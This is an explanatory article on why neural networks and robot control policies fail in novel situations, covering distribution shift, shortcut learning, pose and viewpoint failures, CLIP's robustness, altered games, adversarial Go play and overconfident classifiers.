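# Why neural networks and robots fail in novel situations

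## What counts as a novel situation, and how the failures are explained

Neural networks, and the robots that run on them, can perform a task almost without error under the conditions their builders prepared them for, then fail after a change that most people would hardly notice. Researchers call this brittleness, meaning a sharp loss of performance after a change that leaves the task feasible and that people usually cope with. People complained of brittleness before today's networks existed. It affects image classifiers and driverless cars as much as robot arms, and specialists still disagree about its cause.

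The clearest measurements come from robot arms. In ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, the arm must pick up a grocery item and put it in a basket. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, tested a well-known robot-control network, π0.5, on these ten tasks. With every item in its usual place, the network succeeded in all 200 trials. When the item was moved 14 cm, it succeeded in about 60% of trials, and at 28 cm in 11% or 7%, depending on the direction of the move. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *LIBERO-PRO* that when such networks miss, the gripper goes to where the item was during training.

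A situation is novel for a system when it differs from what training or design prepared the system for, in a way that matters to the task. Hardly any camera frame matches an earlier one pixel for pixel, but networks routinely handle such differences, so they don't make a situation novel. A failure is a sign of brittleness only if the task was feasible. At 35 cm along one axis, the item is beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks, so failures in those tasks don't indicate brittleness. But π0.5 also failed every trial in the other five, and those failures do count as brittleness.

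### Networks, training and policies

A neural network, also called a connectionist system, is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. In a program that sorts pet photographs, the input is the brightness of every pixel and the output is one score for "cat" and one for "dog". Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Without the layers and the nonlinear step, a brighter pixel at a given spot would have to count as evidence for "dog" in every picture or in none, which is absurd because what a pixel indicates depends on the pixels around it. This example comes from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

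Training sets the weights. Developers collect examples, each an input x with its right answer y, and choose a loss, a number that is larger the more wrong the network's answer f(x) is. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Many different rules can fit the same examples equally well, so which one the network learns depends on the architecture, the details of the algorithm and chance.

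In a robot, the network is usually a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Zhou and colleagues write it as π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given the current observation o and the instruction l. A vision-language-action model, such as π0.5, is a network that takes in camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. Many of these models learn by imitation. People steer the arm through the task, and training fits the network to the recorded pairs of observation and movement. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task, with almost the same layout each time. Unlike a network that sorts photos, a policy changes the scene through its output and so helps determine its own next input.

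### Why a good score in training guarantees nothing elsewhere

Call the training distribution P. It is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. Call the mix of cases in actual use Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. The expected error of a network f under P is its average loss over cases drawn from P:

error(f, P) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

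The error under Q is the same average over cases drawn from Q. The difference between them is the price of the shift, and the theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it a term of its own:

error(f, Q) = error(f, P) + gap(f, P→Q).

Developers can estimate error(f, P) by testing the network on new examples from P, but no number of these examples will measure the gap. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to the standard LIBERO test, whose tasks repeat the training tasks with displacements too small to see.

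No learning method can bound the gap without an assumption that links P to Q. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a deliberately perverse example in which, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The photographs stay the same, but all the answers are wrong, and nothing in the old data could have given warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a proof that comes closer to practice. Suppose a tenth of the cases in use fall in a region A where P has no cases. Imagine two worlds where the right answers are identical outside A and opposite inside it. Both worlds produce the same training data, so the learner ends up with the same network in both. On each case in A, that network is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its errors in A, measured as a share of all cases, therefore add up to 10% across the two worlds, so in at least one world it gets 5% or more of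 all cases wrong, even with a perfect score in training.

With assumptions, part of the guarantee returns. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for two-way classification that

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

For any two rules the learner could have adopted, we can compare how often they disagree under P with how often they disagree under Q; d is twice the largest such difference. The last term, λ, is the combined error, under P and Q together, of the single rule that does best on both. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many people's mail and then given to a new user. Here d is small if the new user's mail resembles the old mail, and λ is small if people broadly agree on what spam is. Developers can estimate d without any spam labels by training a second classifier to tell the old mail from the new.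 They have to assume λ, because it depends on correct labels that nobody has collected yet. The bound only limits how large the error can be, so a network may still do well where d is large.

### Four kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. One example is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. *Dive into Deep Learning* also describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Because it had too few healthy volunteers of that age, it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, and would have been useless on real patients. The displaced grocery item is another case of covariate shift, because the correct movement for that camera image never changed, but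 the demonstrations contained no such image.

In label shift, the correct answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Influenza produces the same symptoms in July as in January, but a cough is more likely to mean influenza in January, so a diagnostic program tuned to summer frequencies will miss cases in winter.

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, a coat that was stylish five years ago may be out of style now. The right answer can also differ by place. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation program that is correct in one state can be wrong in another.

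In adversarial shift, someone studies the system and picks inputs that make it fail, as spammers do when they reword their messages to get past a filter. A Viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM gives an extreme example, in which a network trained on stop signs no longer recognises one after someone alters a small percentage of the pixels.

Real events mix these kinds of novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a driverless car that takes a tunnel because the usual bridge is closed. The car may encounter both unfamiliar images and unfamiliar rules. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. The statistical correction for covariate shift weights each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that cases common in use count for more. This fails where P(x) is zero, as it is in many novel situations,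 because the weight is infinite and there are no training examples to reweight.

### From brittle rules to graceful degradation

The first programs to be criticized as brittle were the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. They used rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists, rather than neural networks. MYCIN, built at Stanford, recommended antibiotics and did well within its field. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline, but the patient would die before the treatment ended. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria and drugs but not how events unfold over time. Perlis (2010) later wrote in *BICA and Beyond* that brittle systems break when circumstances force them beyond what their designers explicitly provided for.

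In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the connectionists David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues argued that a network that spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights should show graceful degradation. Its performance should drop only slightly if it loses a few units or the input is blurred, whereas a program that loses a rule may stop working.

Spreading knowledge over many weights protects a network against disturbances that are small or uncorrelated, such as noise and damage. If a unit averages n inputs, independent random errors of size σ partly cancel, so the average is off by only about σ/√n. Deleting one input in a thousand barely changes it. But moving the camera changes the inputs together, and if each shifts by δ in the same direction, the average shifts by δ too. The network has no such protection against a coherent change that takes the input outside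 the range of its training examples.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot policies on the LIBERO tasks while varying seven factors, including sensor noise, lighting, camera position and the arm's starting pose. Modest changes to the camera position or starting pose cut some leading models' success rates from 95% to below 30%. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model called w²VLA scored 88.1% under sensor noise, half a percentage point below its normal rate, but 9.8% when the camera position changed.

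Some networks fail under noise and some cope with a new viewpoint, and a network's tolerance of one change is poor evidence that it will tolerate another. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, an older model, scored 15.2% under sensor noise. LaST₀, a recent one, scored 80.2% with the camera moved but only 36.3% when the arm began from an unfamiliar pose.

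### Six explanations and what would test them

The proof about uncovered regions applies to people as well as machines. A person who finds the salad dressing on the other side of the table may have no more experience of that exact scene than the robot has. The person succeeds by assuming that a bottle is the same bottle wherever it stands, and this assumption provides the missing link between P and Q. The explanations of brittleness disagree about what provides such links in people and why machines lack them.

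One common answer is that networks lack flexible integration, the ability to combine separately learned skills and information in ways they have never practised. Some versions blame the lack of a controller like the one the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed for non-routine human action. If this account is right, a system will succeed at each part of a task but fail at the whole, and adding machinery for combination will fix the failure without any change to the training data. Zhou and colleagues report a policy that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when the instruction asked for both. This is weak evidence for the account, because a policy that merely replays stored movements would fail in the same way. The account would be undermined if an unchanged network learned to combine its skills from more varied examples alone. Failures that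 involve nothing to combine, such as when a single item is 28 cm out of place, also count against it.

Others attribute the failures to networks' lack of an evolutionary history. Animals begin life with structure shaped by natural selection, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued, whereas a network typically begins with random weights. The Viewpoint in Communications of the ACM adds that evolution gave animals many different networks, acquired in different periods, which check one another's outputs. If this explanation is right, newborn or inexperienced animals should handle changes that make heavily trained machines fail, and a network with well-chosen built-in structure should outperform one without it when both are trained on the same data. The explanation would be wrong if a network that started without such structure became as robust as an animal through training alone. The Viewpoint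 acknowledges that brains are fragile too, since optical illusions and natural lures fool them.

The claim that networks handle novel stimuli poorly is harder to test, because stated loosely it only restates the failure. To explain the failure, it has to specify which stage goes wrong. The network might misread the unfamiliar input, or it might produce no signal that the input is unfamiliar and carry on as usual. Perlis argues that all brittle systems lack the ability to handle such anomalies. On this view, a correct description of the scene or a timely alarm should restore performance. Some of the behaviour fits this view. When the bottle was removed from the table, the policies that Zhou and colleagues tested still closed the gripper where it had stood, and replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. A robot that located the bottle correctly, registered that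 something was odd, and still did the wrong thing would be evidence against the claim.

The first rival account is that the training data vary too little, which lets the network rely on shortcuts, cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. If an object is always in the same place, for example, the network can find it by location instead of appearance. If so, the network should fail exactly when the cue stops being reliable, and should stop failing once the training data include such cases. Failures that persisted after such training would count against this account. Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 training runs from LIBERO's demonstrations, randomizing the position of every object. When the object was moved 28 cm along one axis, their policy, trained on these runs, succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 11% for π0.5. Along the other axis, the rates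 were 50% and 7%. The difference is large, but it comes from a company's preprint and was measured in simulation. Their policy also received an explicit list of object positions, and they did not measure how much the data and the list each contributed.

In compounding error, a small mistake leads a robot into a state absent from its demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. A policy with this problem predicts the right movement on recorded scenes but fails when its own movements determine what it sees next, and it fails more often on long tasks than on short ones. Training on examples of recovery from mistakes should help a great deal. Compounding error cannot be the main problem when the first movement is already wrong, such as when the arm immediately moves towards an empty spot. It also does not explain why a classifier misreads a single photograph.

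The remaining explanation is that the weights are fixed before use. In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that people still supply most of the adaptation credited to machines, by choosing prompts, data and settings for each new task. If so, a fixed policy should still make the same mistake on its tenth attempt, while one that can learn from a few failures should stop making it. One objection is that people often succeed on the first attempt, before they could have learned anything from the new situation. Another is that learning during use is not enough if it is slow. Perlis describes programs that kept learning throughout and still recovered poorly after experimenters switched the rewards.

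All six explanations can be partly true, because they describe different stages of the same failure. Near-identical demonstrations teach the robot to associate the bottle with one place, the arm reaches there, nothing signals a problem, the empty gripper produces images that no demonstration contained, and the network's weights don't change. Fixing any one stage might make the trial succeed, so a successful fix does not show that its stage was the only cause. It also may not identify what people rely on. Training on a hundred thousand rearranged tabletops could give a robot the assumption that objects keep their identity when they move, but a child could have acquired that assumption some other way.

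## Relying on cues that hold only in the training data

The arm that reaches for where the salad dressing used to be is following a rule that was correct in every demonstration it learned from, so training never penalized the rule. Image classifiers and game-playing programs learn the same kind of rule. Ordinary training favours a shortcut whenever the shortcut predicts the training answers better than the cue the developers had in mind.

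### How training settles on a shortcut

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the training set has equal numbers of each. Each photograph offers two cues. The background, grass or sand, agrees with the label in 95% of the images. The animal's shape, as well as the network can read it, agrees in 85%, and the two cues err independently. Let b be +1 if the background points to "cow" and −1 if it points to "camel", and let s do the same for shape. The simplest possible network adds the two cues, each multiplied by a weight, and answers "cow" if the total is positive:

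score = w_b · b + w_s · s.

Both weights start at zero. With the standard loss for two-way classification, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to how much more often its cue is right than wrong. That margin is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the background and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for shape, so the background gains weight faster from the start. The weights stop growing when the score matches the true odds in the training data. For independent cues, this happens when each weight equals the log odds that its cue is right:

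w_b = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and w_s = ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73.

When the cues conflict, the network follows the background because the background's weight, 2.94, is larger than the shape's, 1.73. Shape therefore never changes the answer, and the network is right in 95% of training cases, exactly as often as the background cue is.

Relying on the background is the best available rule for classifying the training images, and training applies no other standard. Background and shape conflict in 18.5% of these images, and the background is right in about three quarters of those conflicts. A network that relied on shape instead would classify 85% of the training images correctly, and further training would push it back towards using the background.

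In a region where cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often, the background carries no information about which animal is present. The network's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, although shape alone would still give 85%. The network does give shape considerable weight, but the background determines its answer whenever the two cues conflict.

More varied photographs would help, but more of the same kind would not, since a million images with 95% agreement lead to the same weights as ten thousand. If the developers paste a random background into a share r of the training images, the background agrees with the label in 0.95 − 0.45r of the full training set. Once r passes 22%, agreement drops below 85% and the network starts to follow shape when shape and background conflict. Accuracy in the new region then jumps from 50% to 85%. Accuracy on the original photographs drops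 from 95% to 85%, so a developer who looked only at the usual test score would conclude that the change had made the network worse.

Real networks have to construct their cues from pixels rather than starting with two separate ones. A network may rely on a cue that is easy to compute instead of one that predicts slightly better but takes more layers to extract. This makes shortcuts harder to predict than in the two-cue calculation.

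### Small patches and whole shapes

For years, most image classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A network can classify many ImageNet photographs correctly without seeing a whole object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks that could examine only patches 9 pixels square and could not use the arrangement of the patches. The right category was among these networks' five best guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard network without this restriction.

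Geirhos and colleagues tested which cue ordinary networks follow by showing people and networks pictures in which two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%. The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch-based networks' accuracy fell to 10.0% on the repainted images, which confirms that the repainting had removed the local cues. A ResNet-50 with the same architecture as before, trained on the repainted images, chose the shape in 81% of the conflicts because texture no longer helped it classify the images. The background likewise stops helping in the cow example once enough backgrounds are random.

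The finding became famous as "texture bias", but researchers have since heavily criticized the test behind it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict pictures carry the texture across the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raises an ordinary network's shape score about as much as training on repainted images does. Some of the jump to 81% may therefore come from ignoring the background rather than from seeing shape.

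The score can also mislead because it doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network recognising 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one recognising 80% and 20%. When conventional networks could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they usually recognised neither cue, naming the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%.

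Burgert and colleagues used a simpler test without conflicting cues. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was smoothed away, so it can't rely mainly on texture. It kept 83% when the picture was cut into a three-by-three grid and the tiles were shuffled, so it hardly needed the overall layout. With a six-by-six grid, which breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network seems to depend on medium-sized parts, such as an ear or a wheel. On the same six-by-six test, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. "Texture" was probably the wrong word, but the larger claim still holds: the networks relied on local evidence that was enough for ImageNet, and a change in training alone could reduce this reliance.

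Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, modelled training on infant vision. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast and faintly coloured images, and their vision sharpens over years. The researchers degraded the training photographs in the same way, then gradually improved them. In one variant of ResNet-50, this training raised the shape score from 0.34 to 0.90, though this is the disputed conflict score. A separate test, with simple shapes hidden in the layout of a natural scene, is more persuasive. The infant-style network named 36% of the hidden shapes, against 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 15% for GPT-4o and 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the two commercial models had far more training data and were explicitly told to look for a shape. All of these scores are poor compared with the performance of people,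 who find such shapes without effort.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Photographs of school buses mostly show them from the front or the side, and rarely show one lying on its roof. A network can therefore learn what a bus looks like from the usual angles without learning anything about its three-dimensional shape. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this with computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. Each object was placed against a plain grey background, so that only the object could help identify it, and the pictures were shown to Inception-v3, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time. The network named 83% correctly from common viewpoints. With random rotations and positions, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Rotating an object by as little as 8 degrees could change a correct answer into a wrong one.

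The 3% figure overstates how brittle the networks are. Many of the random positions put the object so far from the camera that it looks tiny, and Alcorn and colleagues concede that naming an object in an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. They also did not test people on the same pictures.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and in odd poses. They asked people and networks to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Half of the 24 participants first saw each picture for 150 milliseconds and the other half for 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut off further processing. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

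| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the networks, because the team picked nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. But even on the poses that EfficientNet got right, the five vision networks averaged only 80%, while people were almost perfect. The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the errors either, since all five networks scored between 91% and 100% on the same objects turned by just 10 degrees.

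Gemini's result suggests that by 2024 a large commercial model could overcome this particular weakness. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), models could usually detect that an object had rotated but had difficulty judging how far. Nine open-source vision-language models averaged 84.2% accuracy at detecting rotation, but scored 37% and 39% on two versions of the task of judging its extent. Guessing gives 33% on that task, and people scored 93% and 89%. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern.

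Recognising whole places from a new viewpoint is harder still. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify a place they had been shown, either from the same viewpoint or from one at least 45 degrees away. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 100% of the trials from the original viewpoint and 31% of the others, where guessing would have given 25%. Larger open models were no better at recognising places from new viewpoints. As Qwen2.5-VL grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), its score from the original viewpoint rose from 30% to 75%, but its score from new viewpoints fell from 29% to 20%. Luna's accuracy from new viewpoints ranged from 15% to 75% across versions of the test that differed in size, so the failure is not absolute. Still, a model that recognises a place perfectly from one viewpoint and barely at all from another has mostly learned how the place looks from the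 first.

Two experiments on training networks with more views of objects seem to contradict each other. Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of their 30 objects in bad poses to the training data of an older network, AlexNet. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only to 89.2%. The network had learned how those particular buses and trucks look upside down, but hardly anything about how objects in general look upside down. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested VGGT, a network trained on many views of the same scenes, on picking the odd one out among pictures of objects, including abstract shapes with no name. VGGT scored 83.0%, compared with 78.9% for more than 300 people on the same trials and 28.5% for the single-view network that serves as its first stage.

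A likely reason for the difference is that AlexNet could reduce its loss by memorizing the extra appearances of 30 objects, while VGGT had to relate different views to one another across a great variety of scenes. Memorizing individual views would help little with that.

### Why training on the web helps

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned by matching 400 million images from the web to their captions. It handled sketches, odd viewpoints and unfamiliar surroundings much better than classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, a test set that repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, CLIP's accuracy was 6 percentage points lower than on the original test, compared with a drop of about 12 points for ordinary classifiers.

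A better network usually does better on every test, so a higher score on sketches doesn't by itself demonstrate robustness. Researchers therefore fit a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on ImageNet, using ordinary ImageNet classifiers. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

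In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) attributed CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training images, after ruling out other ways it differed from earlier classifiers. To test the role of language, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained one network on the captions, in the manner of CLIP, and another on the category labels of the same photographs. The network trained on captions was no more robust. They then took a more diverse collection of 15 million captioned images, turned the captions into labels by searching for category names, and discarded the text. A classifier trained on these labels was about as good as one trained in the manner of CLIP. Earlier work had ruled out the quantity of data by finding that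 training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use varied images that nobody had sorted into categories.

This fits the cow example, which predicts that adding more varied training data, rather than more of the same, changes which cue a network relies on. Language may still influence the choice of cue. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks guided by language during training follow shape more often when it conflicts with texture. But given the criticisms of the conflict test, a change in that score does not establish effective robustness.

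CLIP may not have faced a novel situation when tested on sketches, because its training images came from the web, which has many sketches, though the same test may be new to a classifier trained on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches in one popular test, while ImageNet contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly named 69% of the sketches with a near-copy in its training data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar.

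They then made the web collection no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. For each test image, they found its nearest neighbour in ImageNet and deleted every web image that resembled the test image more closely than that neighbour did. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its overall accuracy dropped only slightly. Near-copies of the test images therefore cannot be the main reason for CLIP's success.

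The experiment removed only the closest matches to each test sketch, so other sketches remained in the web collection and may have taught the network what line drawings are like. Some of the same researchers later removed whole styles instead of individual images, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). Networks trained only on natural photographs did considerably worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that training examples in the same style as the test images explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

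These models mostly succeed because they have seen similar images in training, not because they have learned to extrapolate. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, describe how this can look like extrapolation. A flexible model fitted to points along a curve predicts well between the points and badly beyond them. If the points cover nearly everything that happens in the world, almost any new case falls between them, so the model rarely has to extrapolate. Their example is a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, which also recognises people it has never seen. They expect that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained without them. On this account, more data widens the range of cases in which a network is reliable, but that range still has limits.

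### Games with an altered board

A program that learns a game by playing it can produce as much training data as its developers can pay for, but the data all come from one version of the game, and often from one style of play. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a network on Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen, a change a person would barely notice, the network played far worse. The paddle's height had never varied in training, so the network could play well there without taking it into account. The team's own program, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, kept playing well after the change. But it received the scene already divided into objects, a considerable advantage, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a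 network could learn such rules from pixels.

If an altered game is harder, a drop in score doesn't show that a program relied on a shortcut. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Not Even Close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) ruled out added difficulty as the cause by altering Atari games to make them easier. People played as well as before, but the trained programs lost a large part of their scores across several learning methods and network designs.

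In Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. When researchers made the opponent stand still after hitting the ball, which should have made the game easier for the other player, programs trained to play Pong missed balls they would normally have returned. They had been using the opponent's paddle as a cue, even though the ball was visible the whole time.

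KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, learned from an enormous number of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games with KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. A human expert learned this method and used it successfully without help from a computer.

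KataGo presumably evaluates the safety of its stones with a rule that works for the formations that two strong players produce but fails for rings. Training on millions more games between strong players would do little to correct the rule, because those games would contain few rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested three defences against the attack: extra training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the old ring. This resembles AlexNet's partial success with upside-down vehicles, where training fixed the cases it covered and little beyond them. The Go test is harsher, though, because the attacker searches for any remaining weakness.

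### Whether people take the same shortcuts

People rely on shortcuts too, so comparing networks with people may make people seem more reliable than they are. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a photograph from a street demonstration in 2020. The woman who posted it was horrified because she thought a man in it was carrying an assault rifle. When other people pointed out the rain and the open umbrellas in the background, she agreed at once that he was carrying a closed umbrella. Recent news had led her to expect guns. A more systematic example is that people are worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they rarely meet. Hasson and colleagues expect the same effect in a network with a gap in its training data.

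The experiment by Ollikka and colleagues partly supports the objection, because people also struggle to recognize objects in unusual poses at a first glance. Those who saw such an object for 40 milliseconds were right 69.8% of the time, hardly better than the vision networks.

But people and the networks made different mistakes. The five other networks were 80% accurate on the poses EfficientNet got right and 54% accurate on those it got wrong. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets, even at 40 milliseconds. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people saw from the overall structure that it couldn't be one. People given little time had trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks recognised it by the pattern on its surface. If people take a shortcut at first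 glance, they rely more often on overall form than on details.

The larger difference is that people improve when they have more time. They reached 88.4% accuracy with 150 milliseconds and made almost no mistakes when they could look for as long as they liked, which was about two seconds on average. Some of this improvement happens too early to come from conscious reasoning or from looking at each part of the object in turn. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may come from signals travelling back from later to earlier stages of the visual system. The five vision networks pass each picture through their layers only once and have no comparable second stage.

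A second look may not be the only way to succeed. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people who had unlimited time, but the experiment does not show whether it used some equivalent of a second look or whether its training data contained more examples of overturned furniture.

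## Failing to notice that a situation is new

People who glimpse an overturned chair and can't name it usually realise that something is odd and look again. An ordinary image classifier labels the object whether or not its training data contained anything similar. A network may handle novel stimuli poorly because it gives no sign that they are unfamiliar, or because it gives a sign but has no useful response to it, and a better detector can fix only the first fault.

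### How a classifier becomes sure of a wrong answer

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per category. To turn scores into something like probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, an operation called softmax. With two categories and scores f₁ and f₂, the confidence in the first is

e^f₁ / (e^f₁ + e^f₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f₁ − f₂)).

The network's confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The formula doesn't include how many training examples resembled the input.

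Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by a single measurement x, and its score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by x. In training, x lay between −2 and 2, so the network's confidence never exceeded 88%. If it is then given an animal unlike any in training, with x = 5, it classifies the animal as a dog with 99.3% confidence, higher than for any dog in training. At x = 10, its confidence would be 99.995%.

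*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network behaves this way. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network only multiplies and adds, so it is equivalent to one linear formula. Other inputs activate other units, so the whole network is made up of finitely many linear pieces. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a piece it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. Unless the two leading scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows with distance and confidence approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, provided no piece gives two categories identical weights, which would be very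 unusual in a trained network.

A popular correction divides all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. Dividing by 10 turns a gap of 5 into 0.5, but farther from the training data the gap reaches 50 and the confidence returns to 99.3%. Letting the network decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network is most confident on these inputs. The problem depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds strongly near one stored example, and its response fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the network's confidence is almost equal for all categories.

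Hein and colleagues also tried a remedy for ReLU networks. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every category equal confidence on them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant that drew the most confidence, and trained on that instead. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that an added "none of these" category can be designed to outscore the original categories far from the training data.

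The theorem explains less of everyday brittleness than its fame suggests. It applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but a pixel's brightness has a maximum. Even within that limit, a search can find noise images that a network classifies with high confidence. More importantly, many of the failures in earlier sections happened close to the training data. A table with the bottle missing differs from the training scene in only a small patch of pixels. Neither cows nor sand are new to the cow-and-camel network, but it uses the background as a shortcut and calls a cow on sand a camel with 77% confidence. That answer was right 77% of the time in the original photographs, but it is right only 15% of the time in the region where the background carries no information about the animal.

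### Novelty detectors and their thresholds

The simplest novelty detector raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. It fails whenever the network is confidently wrong. *SAFE* (2025) applied the idea to vision-language-action models that choose each movement from a list of numbered codes and give every code a probability. It scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for guessing. On tasks left out of the detectors' training, four versions of the confidence score averaged between 54% and 62%.

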